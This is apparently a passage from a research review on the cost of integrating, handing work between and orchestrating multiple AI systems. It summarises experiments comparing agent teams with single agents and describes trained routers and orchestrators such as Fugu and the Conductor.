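Businesses have tried to build large systems from separate services before, an approach called service-oriented architecture. According to Klein and Wieczorek, new coordination costs often used up the savings. Networks failed halfway through a job, data formats kept changing, and different services used the same field name with different meanings. Some companies installed a central hub, called an enterprise service bus, that translated messages into a standard format, but the translations broke whenever a connected system changed.

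Such a hub reduces the number of connections for n systems from n(n−1)/2 to n, so its failure suggests that the number of connections was not the main problem. Klein and Wieczorek think language models will do better because they can act as "fuzzy universal adapters", matching data between formats without hand-written rules. That should help with unfamiliar formats, but less with interpreting what the data means, because an adapter may guess wrong without causing an error.

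Current AI standards include MCP and Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents pass work to one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites both as signs that an economy of interacting agents is coming. Such standards may also help general capability emerge from a network of limited agents, which is a question of safety rather than cost.

MCP has spread quickly, and by October 2026 the official registry alone held 49,562 records. But many MCP servers are of little use. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 projects and classed more than half as low-value or abandoned.

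Connections need upkeep because protocols change. A July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), for example, removed the exchange of messages that used to open each connection. For *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) contacted the same random sample of 1,000 servers in October and November. In November, they could tell which version 549 of the servers used, and 73% of those responded only to the old one. Software that used only the new version could therefore have connected to 27% of the 549, while software that used only the old version could have connected to 95%.

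Servers were slow to adopt the new version. Of the 422 servers that had responded only to the old version in October and were still readable in November, 27 had added the new one, and 16 of those were under a single domain. Over the same month, the number of servers that Wang and colleagues could not reach rose from 40 to 119, although some may have come back later. MCP's rules set no date for retiring old versions, so operators have little reason to upgrade quickly.

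Connections made through a common protocol therefore need ongoing maintenance. Each major revision of the protocol requires up to n updates, unless the software that calls the systems supports several versions. This is still far less work than maintaining hundreds of thousands of separate connections.

An open protocol also leaves the company that runs the orchestrator with a lot of power. Hydari and Muzaffar (the latter works at the AI company Ensi.ai) point out that this company can change which tools its agent tries first, or build its own replacement for a popular tool. A specialist that tailors its product to one orchestrator may find it expensive to leave.

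### Replacing one part

If standard connections made systems interchangeable, a company could easily replace the model inside a product. Many companies already use gateways, which let engineers switch models by changing one line of code. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey by the technology publication VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system in the previous year while keeping the application around it.

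Of those that had swapped one model for another, 70% needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering work, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% found the swap almost effortless. In 55% of cases, the new model did as well as the old one or better. The other 45% either had to rework the application because performance fell or went back to the original model.

The survey had no questions about which parts needed rework or whether the companies used a gateway, but the accompanying interviews suggest why a standard connection is not enough. Engineers write instructions, tools and tests to suit how one model behaves, and the next model may respond differently. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the software company Box, expects the code around a model to make more difference than the choice among leading models, so Box tests the two together.

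Fine-tuning also does not carry over to a new model. Ren Zhang, who leads AI products at PayPal, said the company now fine-tunes less, partly because it has to repeat the work for every new model. This matters for a portfolio in which most systems are tuned versions of a few general models. If 1,000 systems each changed models once a year, and each change took one engineer three weeks, the changes alone would occupy about 65 engineers. AI could do much of that work, but a person or an AI system would still have to check that each system worked as well as before.

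### Where to divide the work

The effort needed to hand work over also depends on where the work is divided. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps that a firm divides among workers and AI. Whoever takes over has to learn what has happened so far, why, and what state the work is in. This is easy after a natural break, such as a finished design, but hard partway through a task. A professor wipes the board during a lecture even though a cleaner would charge less, because finding and briefing a cleaner would take longer than wiping it.

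In one of their examples, three tasks require skill levels of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 hours. A worker's hourly wage equals the sum of the skill levels of the tasks in their job. If hand-offs took no time, three specialists would be cheapest, at a cost of 3 + 2 + 4 = 9. But handing over takes 3 hours after the first task and half an hour after the second, which raises the cost of three specialists to 18.5. Having one person do the first two tasks and another do the third then costs slightly less, at 18. One person doing everything would cost 30.

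The cheapest arrangement can change easily. If the first hand-off took two hours instead of three, using three specialists would again be the cheapest option, at a cost of 15.5. Demirer and colleagues suggest that AI may shorten hand-offs by summarising what has happened and drafting the documentation. But AI also shortens the tasks, which makes it cheaper to combine them in one job, so the model doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

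The model is about human jobs, but similar reasoning should apply to a portfolio of AI systems. A broad system costs more to run than a narrow one, much as a worker with more skills earns more. But when work passes between narrow systems, the next one needs the context that the last one built up. One would therefore expect separate systems on either side of a natural break in the work, and a single system where the context is hard to pass on.

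Checking can also favour fewer divisions of the work, because in the same model AI can do several steps in a row while a person checks only the final result. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps. The first takes 25 units of time whether a person does it or checks the AI's version. AI succeeds at the second only 30% of the time, and a person could do it in 6 units. The third is easy for AI. If each step is handled in whichever way takes less time on its own, the sequence takes 35.4 units. If AI does all three steps and repeats the whole sequence until the result passes, it takes only 15.6, mostly because nobody has to check the first step.

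A portfolio could similarly leave a good specialist unused if calling it meant adding another check. But the example assumes that running AI again costs nothing and that the final check catches every earlier mistake. A finished financial report can look fine even when revenue is in the wrong units, and in that case a check halfway through is worth adding.

The evidence for this model is indirect. Demirer and colleagues found that the work tasks people give to AI tend to come one after another, and that a step is more likely to go to AI when the steps around it do. Both patterns appeared in workflows that practitioners had recorded and in an order of tasks generated by a language model. But the study did not measure hand-off costs, so their size remains unknown, both for people and for AI systems.

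### When AI writes the connections

AI agents can now write much of the code that connects systems, and can rewrite it when one of the systems changes. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that this changes what customers buy. Firms used to buy complete packages for accounting or legal work because combining separate parts was too much trouble and they were unwilling to hire someone to do it. An agent can now combine the parts for them.

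Klein and Wieczorek expect the result to be smaller, more specialised firms in fields where knowledge changes quickly. Coase's paper gives a reason for caution. He noted that most inventions change both the cost of using markets and the cost of organising work within a firm. The telephone, for example, could make firms larger or smaller depending on which cost it reduced more. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes an effect that favours large firms instead, since a firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all its others.

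In either case, each connection still has to be checked, even if AI writes the code. Suppose a connection takes ten hours to write and five to check. If AI does all the writing, the hours of human work fall by two-thirds, but 1,000 connections still need 5,000 hours of checking.

Some of the work may also shift to maintaining prompts, where it is less visible. Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "rule debt" for the future work that a company creates when it puts its business rules into prompts and agent instructions. For example, an instruction about which insurance claims need a second review is in effect company policy. When the policy changes, someone has to find and update every prompt that contains it and make sure that they all agree. This is easy with three agents but could be very hard with a thousand, although AI could help with the search.

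AI can do much of the checking too, if there is a reliable way to recognise a correct result. A company could run a new connection on 100 old invoices and compare the totals with its accounts, without anyone reading the code. This would work less well for a connection that passes a new kind of medical case to a specialist, because there may be no past cases to compare. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that making it cheaper to combine services from different suppliers doesn't settle who has to defend the result. A hospital or an auditor may therefore keep paying people to review work that AI could check.

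So AI probably removes most of the cost of integration where tests are cheap and mistakes are easy to reverse. Elsewhere, it probably shifts much of that cost to checking. In the finance example, an agent could write the code that passes revenue from the extractor to the analyst within minutes, and a test on ten old filings would reveal a thousandfold error. But if a connection between two loan-approval systems misread a borrower's income, the lender might not find out until the loans began to default.

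## What experiments show about teams of AI agents

Dividing a job among several AI systems adds hand-offs, each of which can introduce errors, but it also creates chances to check the work. Experiments suggest that whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends heavily on the job. Teams of agents have done much better than single agents on work that splits into independent parts, and much worse on work where each step depends on the last. When the single agent gets as much computation as the team, most of the team's advantage usually disappears.

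### How errors add up

If a job takes 20 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the result, the job succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A checker that catches and corrects four out of five errors cuts the failure rate per step from 5% to 1%, which raises the job's success rate to about 82% (0.99²⁰).

Both figures rest on the assumption that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. In practice, errors cluster in hard jobs. If half of all jobs never failed and the other half had steps that were 90% reliable, the average step would still be 95% reliable, but 56% of jobs would succeed instead of 36%.

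The 82% also assumes that the checker doesn't share the worker's blind spots, which is doubtful if both are copies of one model. If the checker caught only two errors in five, the job would succeed 54% of the time. Copies tend to behave alike. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name.

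Splitting a job into small steps can still work extremely well. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by handling each step as a separate subtask, although few jobs divide so neatly. If each step failed one time in a million, such a task would succeed only 37% of the time, so the steps must have been very reliable. To explain how this might happen, the paper models an agent's chance of failing at a step as depending partly on how much context it has to attend to, and a small subtask needs little.

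### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organising the same work:

- Single agent: one model does everything in one continuous run.
- Independent team: three agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- Centralised team: an orchestrator gives work to three agents, checks what they return and can send them back for up to five rounds.
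- Decentralised team: three agents discuss the problem with one another for three rounds and try to agree.
- Hybrid team: an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also exchange some messages directly.

The researchers tried each arrangement with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. All configurations used the same prompts and tools. Teams and single agents had the same total number of iterations, so each team member got only a share of that total.

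The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with two of the teams.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
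| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |

The largest gain was on financial analysis, where the score rose 80.8%, from 34.9% to 63.1%. The largest drop was on planning, where it fell 70%, from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%.

Financial analysis suits a team because its parts are largely separate. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. A single agent with a limited number of turns tended to search one source after another without getting far into any. The independent team, whose members never communicated, achieved about 70% of the centralised team's gain, so most of the benefit seems to have come from searching in parallel.

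In PlanCraft, each action depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent takes three turns to look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, because a lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues attribute such losses to the way teams split up context. A single agent has the whole history of the job, while each agent in a team has only part of it and has to compress that part into messages for the others. This loses detail and uses up the budget. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average, compared with 27.7 for centralised teams and 44.3 for hybrid ones. With a fixed budget, the extra turns leave less room for thinking about the task itself. Firms face the same hand-off problem when they divide a job among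 workers.

### Do teams stop helping above 45%?

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A capable agent leaves few failures for a team to fix, while coordination adds overhead to every task. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench.

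The general pattern is plausible, but the exact number is uncertain. It is the ratio of two coefficients in a fitted equation. One is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the other loses significance once the analysis accounts for similarities between configurations tested on the same benchmark. The decentralised team was also an exception on Workbench, where it gained 5.6% even though single agents already scored 62.9%. The journal version of the paper, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls the threshold a practical rule for choosing between designs rather than a universal principle.

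The fitted equation explains 37% of the variation in performance on configurations not used to fit it, or 41% with a better measure of each model's ability. It is better at ranking designs, correctly identifying the best of the five in 87% of such cases. But when Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer models, it wrongly predicted every time that the hybrid team would perform best.

If something like the threshold exists, it moves as models improve. A job that needed a team in 2025 may now be easy for one agent, and teams would then help mainly with harder jobs.

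### What the error figures measure

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text agents produce as they work, and don't count wrong answers. By the paper's other measure, the share of tasks that fail, teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks on average, compared with 53% for single agents and 54% for centralised teams.

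A coordinator did catch some kinds of mistake. In about 16–25% of cases, agents working alone left out a relevant fact that had come up earlier, compared with 8% for centralised teams. Hybrid teams had the most coordination problems, such as misread messages or two agents working from different versions of the facts. These affected 12% of their cases, compared with 2% for centralised teams.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) had already identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task or roles, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking. In the finance example, two agents using different units for revenue is a failure of coordination, and a final summary that nobody compares with the filings is a failure of checking.

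In the same year, Anthropic reported that a single agent used about four times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as an ordinary chat, and that its multi-agent research system used about 15 times as many as a chat. A team's work therefore had to be worth nearly four times what a single agent cost to run. Both sets of results come from models that are now several generations old, so they are more useful for suggesting what to test than for estimating current performance.

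### A second agent for business software

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested a simpler division of labour on 729 tasks, such as creating records and ordering equipment, in three business systems. The authors work at ServiceNow, which makes one of the three systems. They compared a single agent, which had a command line and a file system, with a pair in which a planner explored the system and wrote a plan, and an executor carried it out. Both roles used the same model and tools.

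| Model | Single agent | Planner and executor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.7% at $0.56 per task | 74.8% at $0.80 per task |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% at $1.22 per task | 78.8% at $1.41 per task |

With Sonnet, the pair's success rate was 2.1 percentage points higher, and each additional success cost about $11. This difference could easily be chance, since each success rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. With the stronger Opus, the success rates were almost the same. The choice of model mattered much more. A single agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.5% of tasks for $0.09 each.

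Planning seemed to help with some complicated jobs. On ERPNext, a system for managing a company's accounts and stock, it raised Sonnet's success rate from 67.6% to 74.4%. The researchers had labelled more than half of the 24 tasks the pair gained there as hard, typically because they involved several linked records. On GitLab, where tasks were simpler, planning lowered Opus's success rate from 80.2% to 76.1%.

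In the same study, the researchers gave some agents a ready-made catalogue of narrow tools instead of a command line. With Sonnet, these agents succeeded on only 32.9% of tasks. The ServiceNow catalogue had 83 tools, yet 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks needed something that none of them could do. Even on the tasks the catalogues did cover, the tools often couldn't set the right field, and agents using them scored 51.6%, compared with 72.7% for agents with a command line. Replacing the catalogue with one general tool that could send any request raised the overall score to 73.5%. These were off-the-shelf tools rather than specialised AI systems, and a better catalogue would have done better, but the results show that a large collection of narrow tools can still leave many tasks uncovered.

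### Giving the single agent the same computation

Many studies compare a team with one attempt by one model, which favours the team because it gets several attempts. A fairer comparison would let the single model answer several times and use its most common answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies of agent teams. Of 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt, the team tied or lost to repeated attempts in 53. Eight of the studies compared teams with repeated attempts or with a single agent on a similar budget, and in all eight the team did worse on average.

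In one of the reviewed studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time across 14 combinations of model and test. Five agents that debated reached 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a simple vote among the answers those agents gave before the debate reached 74.7%, so the debate took more computation and lowered accuracy by 3.2 points.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of how this can happen. Let *a* be the chance that a wrong agent switches to the right answer in a round of debate, and *b* the chance that a right agent switches to a wrong one. If a fraction *p* of agents start out right, one round changes that fraction by

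(1 − p)a − pb

Debate therefore helps only while *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 30% and *b* = 10%, the limit is 75%. Agents that start at 60% gain six points in the first round, and agents that start at 90% lose six. The model assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same however many agents are right, which is unlikely. Still, it gives a reason to expect a ceiling of the kind Kim and colleagues found, and to doubt that it is 45% for every team.

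Other recent tests mostly had similar results. *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) found that a team only tied with a single agent, at 73.9%, even when the team had two to three times as much computation. In *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026), the results depended on the model. On hard mathematics problems with the same limit on calls, three copies of gpt-oss-120b did better than one, but three copies of Gemma 4 31B did worse.

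There are exceptions. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that structured teams beat a single agent when researchers had badly corrupted the input text, because dividing the work helped the teams pick out what was relevant. Weaker models also gained more from teamwork than stronger ones. The study covered only reasoning about text, but real business data is often messy, so the exception for corrupted input could matter in practice.

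### Do stronger models make better teams?

Newer models have long since overtaken those in the Kim study, and results from the second half of 2026 are mixed. In Anthropic's report, agents searched 15 software projects for security flaws. A group of 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents, which shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the sections assigned to the separate agents. Within those sections, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

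The agents in the group also built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, although they had all started with the same prompt. Anthropic expects this kind of specialisation to prevail eventually. However, searching for flaws is an easy case for a team because one agent missing a flaw doesn't spoil another's work.

Agents do worse when they have to pool what they know. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and the decisive evidence was split among them. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

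*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents had to share something scarce. In one environment, researchers' agents had to divide a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while one Opus 5 agent acting for all the users achieved 64%. Larger teams often stalled. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four ever did anything, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen.

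Much of this was fixable. Teams of four and eight outperformed the single coordinator once they had a lead agent told to rank jobs by value. In a clinic where agents competed for urgent appointments, clearer booking rules raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. The researchers wrote those rules after studying how the teams failed, so a single agent with similar help might have improved too. Still, a team that does badly may only need someone to decide who is responsible for what. The agents served different people, so these results exaggerate the difficulty for a portfolio of systems with one owner and one goal.

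How well an AI agent works alone is a poor guide to how well it works in a team. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found that OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%, even though the agents lost nothing by helping. Those models are old, but newer ones differ in similar ways. When Anthropic had up to 80 agents build a game together, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scored 19 models over 25,960 runs and ranked Gemini 4 Argon first with 76.6, which rose to 82.2 with more reasoning effort. Better models and more reasoning can therefore improve teamwork, but developers probably have to train and test for it separately.

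### Teams of truly different systems

Nearly all these teams use arrangement (c), in which copies of a general model take different roles, so the experiments measure the overhead of coordination and not what narrow systems can do.

Some experiments mix models. Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams that combined stronger and weaker general models on web research. Centralised mixtures scored 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model, while decentralised mixtures scored 2 points above. The researchers tested three pairs of models in both roles, and each pair scored two to five points higher when the weaker model gave the orders and the stronger one did the work. That is mildly encouraging for combining good specialists with a modest orchestrator, though differences this small on 100 tasks could be due to chance. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues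 (2026) paired independently developed models that each had only part of the information, and found that models that do well alone often do much worse together.

None of these teams included a model trained for one field. Kim and colleagues leave such teams to future work, and there seems to be no published experiment comparing a team of narrow models with a general agent at equal cost.

Results for teams of copies could underestimate or overestimate how well specialised teams would do. One of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proofs shows that agents who all have the same information can't learn anything new about the answer by talking, although the extra thinking may still help. A model trained on X-rays has knowledge that its teammates lack, so consulting it could add much more than consulting another copy. Its mistakes would probably also differ from theirs, which would make their checks on each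 other more reliable. But a narrow model is less likely than a general one to detect errors in what a teammate sends it, so hand-offs would need more outside checking.

Teams of specialists should therefore gain more than teams of identical agents on work that divides cleanly, and lose more on work that doesn't. A fair test would give both kinds of team the same budget and include requests outside every specialist's range.

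## What the orchestration layer has to do

The orchestration layer divides a job among the specialised systems, which helps only if the job is divided well. Ordinary software can do much of this for familiar jobs, but an unfamiliar job seems to require some component or person with broad knowledge of the world. Developers have trained small models to direct much larger ones, with good results, but most of the ability still comes from the larger models.

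### Opening a clinic in a new city

Suppose a company that runs an eye clinic asks its portfolio of AI systems to open a second clinic in a city where the company has never worked. Separate systems find premises, apply for licences, hire staff, buy equipment and forecast costs.

The orchestration layer first has to work out what the company wants. "Open a clinic" could mean copying the existing one or treating patients the company can't treat now, and all the later work depends on which it is. The layer then splits the job into tasks, picks a system for each and passes on the information it needs. Suppose the property system finds a cheap building with a lease from March, the hiring system finds nurses who can start in April, and the licensing system expects approval in September. Each result is fine on its own, but together they would have the company paying rent and wages for months before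 it can treat patients. Software can compare the dates if a programmer foresaw the clash, but deciding whether to delay the hiring, pay for an empty building or look for another one takes some knowledge of leases, nurse hiring and licensing.

Then the city rejects the application because the building has only one exit. Applying again won't help because the building needs a redesign, which none of the five systems can do. The layer has to detect that the portfolio lacks an architect. It also has to stop when the work is finished, or when costs have risen so much that the clinic is no longer worth opening.

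The table gives a rough division of these functions by the kind of component that could plausibly handle them.

| Function | Fixed software | Trained router or small orchestrator | Seems to need broad knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the aim | Collect the city, budget and opening date | Recognise the type of request | Realise that a copy of the first clinic would not suit this city |
| Split the job | Follow the checklist from the last opening | Propose steps for jobs like those in training | Add a step that no earlier opening needed |
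| Choose systems | Look up each task in a list | Predict which system will succeed | Judge a system on a task unlike any before |
| Pass on context | Copy listed fields | Select which earlier results each system sees | See that a rule on night deliveries affects the equipment order |
| Check results | Check formats, totals and dates | Send work to a second model | Doubt a plausible but wrong forecast |
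| Resolve conflicts | Apply a fixed priority | Ask for another attempt | Weigh a cheaper site against longer journeys for patients |
| Recover from failure | Retry or use a backup | Switch to a different system | Work out why the city rejected the application |
| Notice a missing capability | Report that no system is listed | Very little at present | Realise that the job now needs an architect |
| Stop | Enforce a limit on time or money | Learn when extra work stops helping | Advise against opening the clinic |

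Descriptions of orchestration tend to focus on the middle rows of the table. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the layer responsible for the order of execution, the dependencies between tasks and the alignment of outputs. *Sakana Fugu*, the Japanese company Sakana AI's announcement of an orchestration product, lists model selection, delegation, verification and synthesis. Handling an unfamiliar request depends at least as much on the first row and the last two.

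### Planning before or during the work

A developer can have a model write the whole workflow in advance, or let it choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 650 standard procedures from business software, each with about five variants that had different inputs or errors. For the fixed version, the model wrote one workflow per procedure without seeing the inputs, and ordinary software ran it on every variant. The workflow could contain branches, loops and error handling. For the step-by-step version, the model saw the inputs and chose one action at a time.

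Working step by step was more accurate than writing a fixed workflow with every model, but the gap has shrunk from 40.7 percentage points with the old GPT-3.5 Turbo to 8.5 with Claude Opus 5. The step-by-step version needed about 23 times as many model calls per procedure, partly because in the other version the model writes the workflow once and software reuses it for all the procedure's variants. Half of the accuracy score measures agreement with a reference run, so a model could lose points for a different but valid solution. Most of the researchers work at Workato, which sells workflow software.

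Fixed workflows improved when developers gave the model more help. Building the workflow piece by piece, with software that rejected invalid pieces, added 10 points on average. Letting the model revise its workflow after test runs added about 6, even on variants not used in the revision. Training the model on 3,000 other workflows added 12. A company that does a job often can therefore do much of the planning once, in advance. But all 650 procedures had a known correct workflow. A project like opening a clinic in an unfamiliar city has none, and nobody can run it several times to see where the plan fails.

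A middle option is to plan only as far as the next milestone. *E3-Orch* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained an orchestrator that proposes a milestone, splits it into subtasks, and marks which depend on others. Independent subtasks run at the same time. The orchestrator then looks at the combined result and either sets another milestone or gives a final answer. For the clinic, the first milestone might be a shortlist of buildings that could legally house it. Checking for a second exit at that point would have avoided the rejected application.

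### Routers and general models as orchestrators

The simplest orchestrator is a hand-written workflow. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used one. Such workflows are cheap to run and easy to inspect, but they can't handle unforeseen cases.

A general language model can handle far more requests. In HuggingGPT, an early example from a 2023 research project, ChatGPT split a request into tasks, chose a specialised model for each from descriptions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and wrote up the results. ChatGPT had no special training for this role.

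Without such training, general models can choose badly. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) gave two models a choice of four models to call and told them to get the best results at the lowest cost. GPT-5 chose itself or its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, in 98% of cases. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, sent 73% of the work to GPT-5, the strongest of the four.

A router is a model that developers train specifically to make this choice. Ideally it would estimate each worker's chance of success, *p*, and pick the worker with the highest value of

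*p* × *V* − *c*

where *V* is the value of a correct result and *c* is the cost of the call. In practice, many routers leave out part of this calculation.

Fugu, the faster of two orchestrators that Sakana released in June 2026, is a router that leaves out the cost. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), a language model reads the request, and a small component attached to it gives each worker a score. Fugu writes no text before choosing, so the choice takes little time. To train it, Sakana ran every worker several times on a large set of questions with known answers. It then turned each worker's success rate *r* into a target probability:

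target for worker *j* = exp(*r*ⱼ/*τ*) / (sum of exp(*r*ₖ/*τ*) over all workers *k*)

The constant *τ* controls how strongly the targets favour the best worker. If *τ* is 0.3, workers with success rates of 90%, 60% and 30% get targets of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

Success rates of 60%, 30% and 0% would give the same targets, because the formula depends only on the differences between workers. The router therefore learns which worker is best, but not whether that worker is good enough. A second stage of training rewards Fugu for completing whole coding sessions, but Fugu still has to pick a worker every time and has no way to report that the portfolio lacks an architect.

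Fugu scored higher than each of three leading models in its pool on 7 of 11 benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, it switched between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 during a task and scored 80.2%, compared with 78.2% for GPT-5.5 alone. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it scored 59.0%, below Opus 4.8's 69.2%. Calling Opus every time might have worked better there, although most of the single-model scores come from the models' makers, who may have run them with more elaborate software.

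A growing portfolio also needs a router that can handle new workers. In the E3-Orch experiments, adding a third worker to the pool lowered the score of an existing router, MasRouter, by roughly eight or nine points. E3-Orch's own orchestrator, which uses a written profile of each worker's abilities, tools and cost, improved slightly.

### Small models that direct larger ones

Reinforcement learning can teach a small model to do more than pick a worker, by rewarding it for the jobs it directs well.

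Su and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, trained Qwen3-8B in this way. The model alternates between reasoning and calling a tool for up to 50 turns, and its tools include web search, a code interpreter and larger models such as GPT-5. A wrong answer gets no reward. The reward for a correct answer is a weighted sum of correctness, low cost, speed and use of the user's preferred tools, with each part scaled against other attempts at the same task. A company with confidential data, for example, could give weight to local search and to models on its own servers, and none to outside services.

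The trained model scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5 with search and code tools. Across that test and FRAMES, which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, the trained model cost an average of 9.2 cents and took 8.2 minutes per question, while GPT-5 cost 30.2 cents and took 19.8 minutes. The trained model also beat GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, a customer-service test, by 80.2% to 77.7%. However, OpenAI had reported a score of 84.2% for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, which the researchers couldn't reproduce, so the saving in cost is clearer than the gain in accuracy.

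Sakana's Conductor writes the whole workflow at once. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to produce three lists: the instructions for each step, the worker that carries them out, and the earlier results that worker is given. The reward is 0 if software can't read the lists, 0.5 if the workflow runs but gives a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is right. Training used only 960 problems. The Conductor learned to use one or two steps for factual questions and three or four for hard programming problems, including steps that check earlier work.

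The Conductor makes about three calls per question on average, so it costs more to run than a single call to one of its workers, but less than most of the other multi-agent methods in the study. Its lead over the best worker was often small. On the 2025 AIME mathematics exam, it scored 93.3% and GPT-5 scored 90.8%, a difference of less than one problem out of 30.

Fugu Ultra, Sakana's slower and more capable product, uses the Conductor's method with newer workers. The table compares each of the three orchestrators with the best single model reported from its pool.

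| Orchestrator and test | Orchestrator | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, Humanity's Last Exam | 37.1% | GPT-5 with basic tools: 35.1% |
| Nielsen and colleagues, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 84.8% |
| Nielsen and colleagues, LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.9% | GPT-5: 82.9% |
| Sakana AI, Fugu Ultra on SWE-Bench Pro | 73.7% | Claude Opus 4.8: 69.2% |
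| Sakana AI, Fugu Ultra on MRCRv2 (finding facts in long texts) | 93.6% | GPT-5.5: 94.8% |

Across Sakana's 11 benchmarks, Fugu Ultra beat the best single model on seven, tied on one and lost on three. Sakana also had it run 123 machine-learning experiments, each building on the last. It had the best average result, but its lead over the next model was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

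Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (September 2026) reported that Fugu Ultra v2 scored 48.3 on Chartography, a chart-reading test. Claude Fable 5, which was not in Ultra's pool of models, scored 29.5. An orchestrator can therefore sometimes beat a leading model outside its pool. Fugu Max, the cheaper of the two new products, directs a larger pool of open and specialised models and costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens.

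E3-Orch gives a reward for each decision, whereas the Conductor gets one reward for the whole workflow. In training, the researchers go back to a decision, try an alternative, and run the rest of the job again several times. They calculate the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision that always failed in the same number of attempts. One success in one attempt gives a reward of 0.83 and four in four give 0.996, so a single success, which may be luck, counts for less than consistent success. Another reward favours efficient decisions. Without it, token use rose by 24–82%, while accuracy fell by less than two points.

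E3-Orch, with GPT-5-mini as its worker, scored 45.7% on GAIA, a set of research questions. The best rival orchestrator scored 43.1%, and a single GPT-5-mini agent with the same tools scored 29.1%. *COLLATOR* (2026) trains a model of similar size to assign each part of a job to a worker with 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

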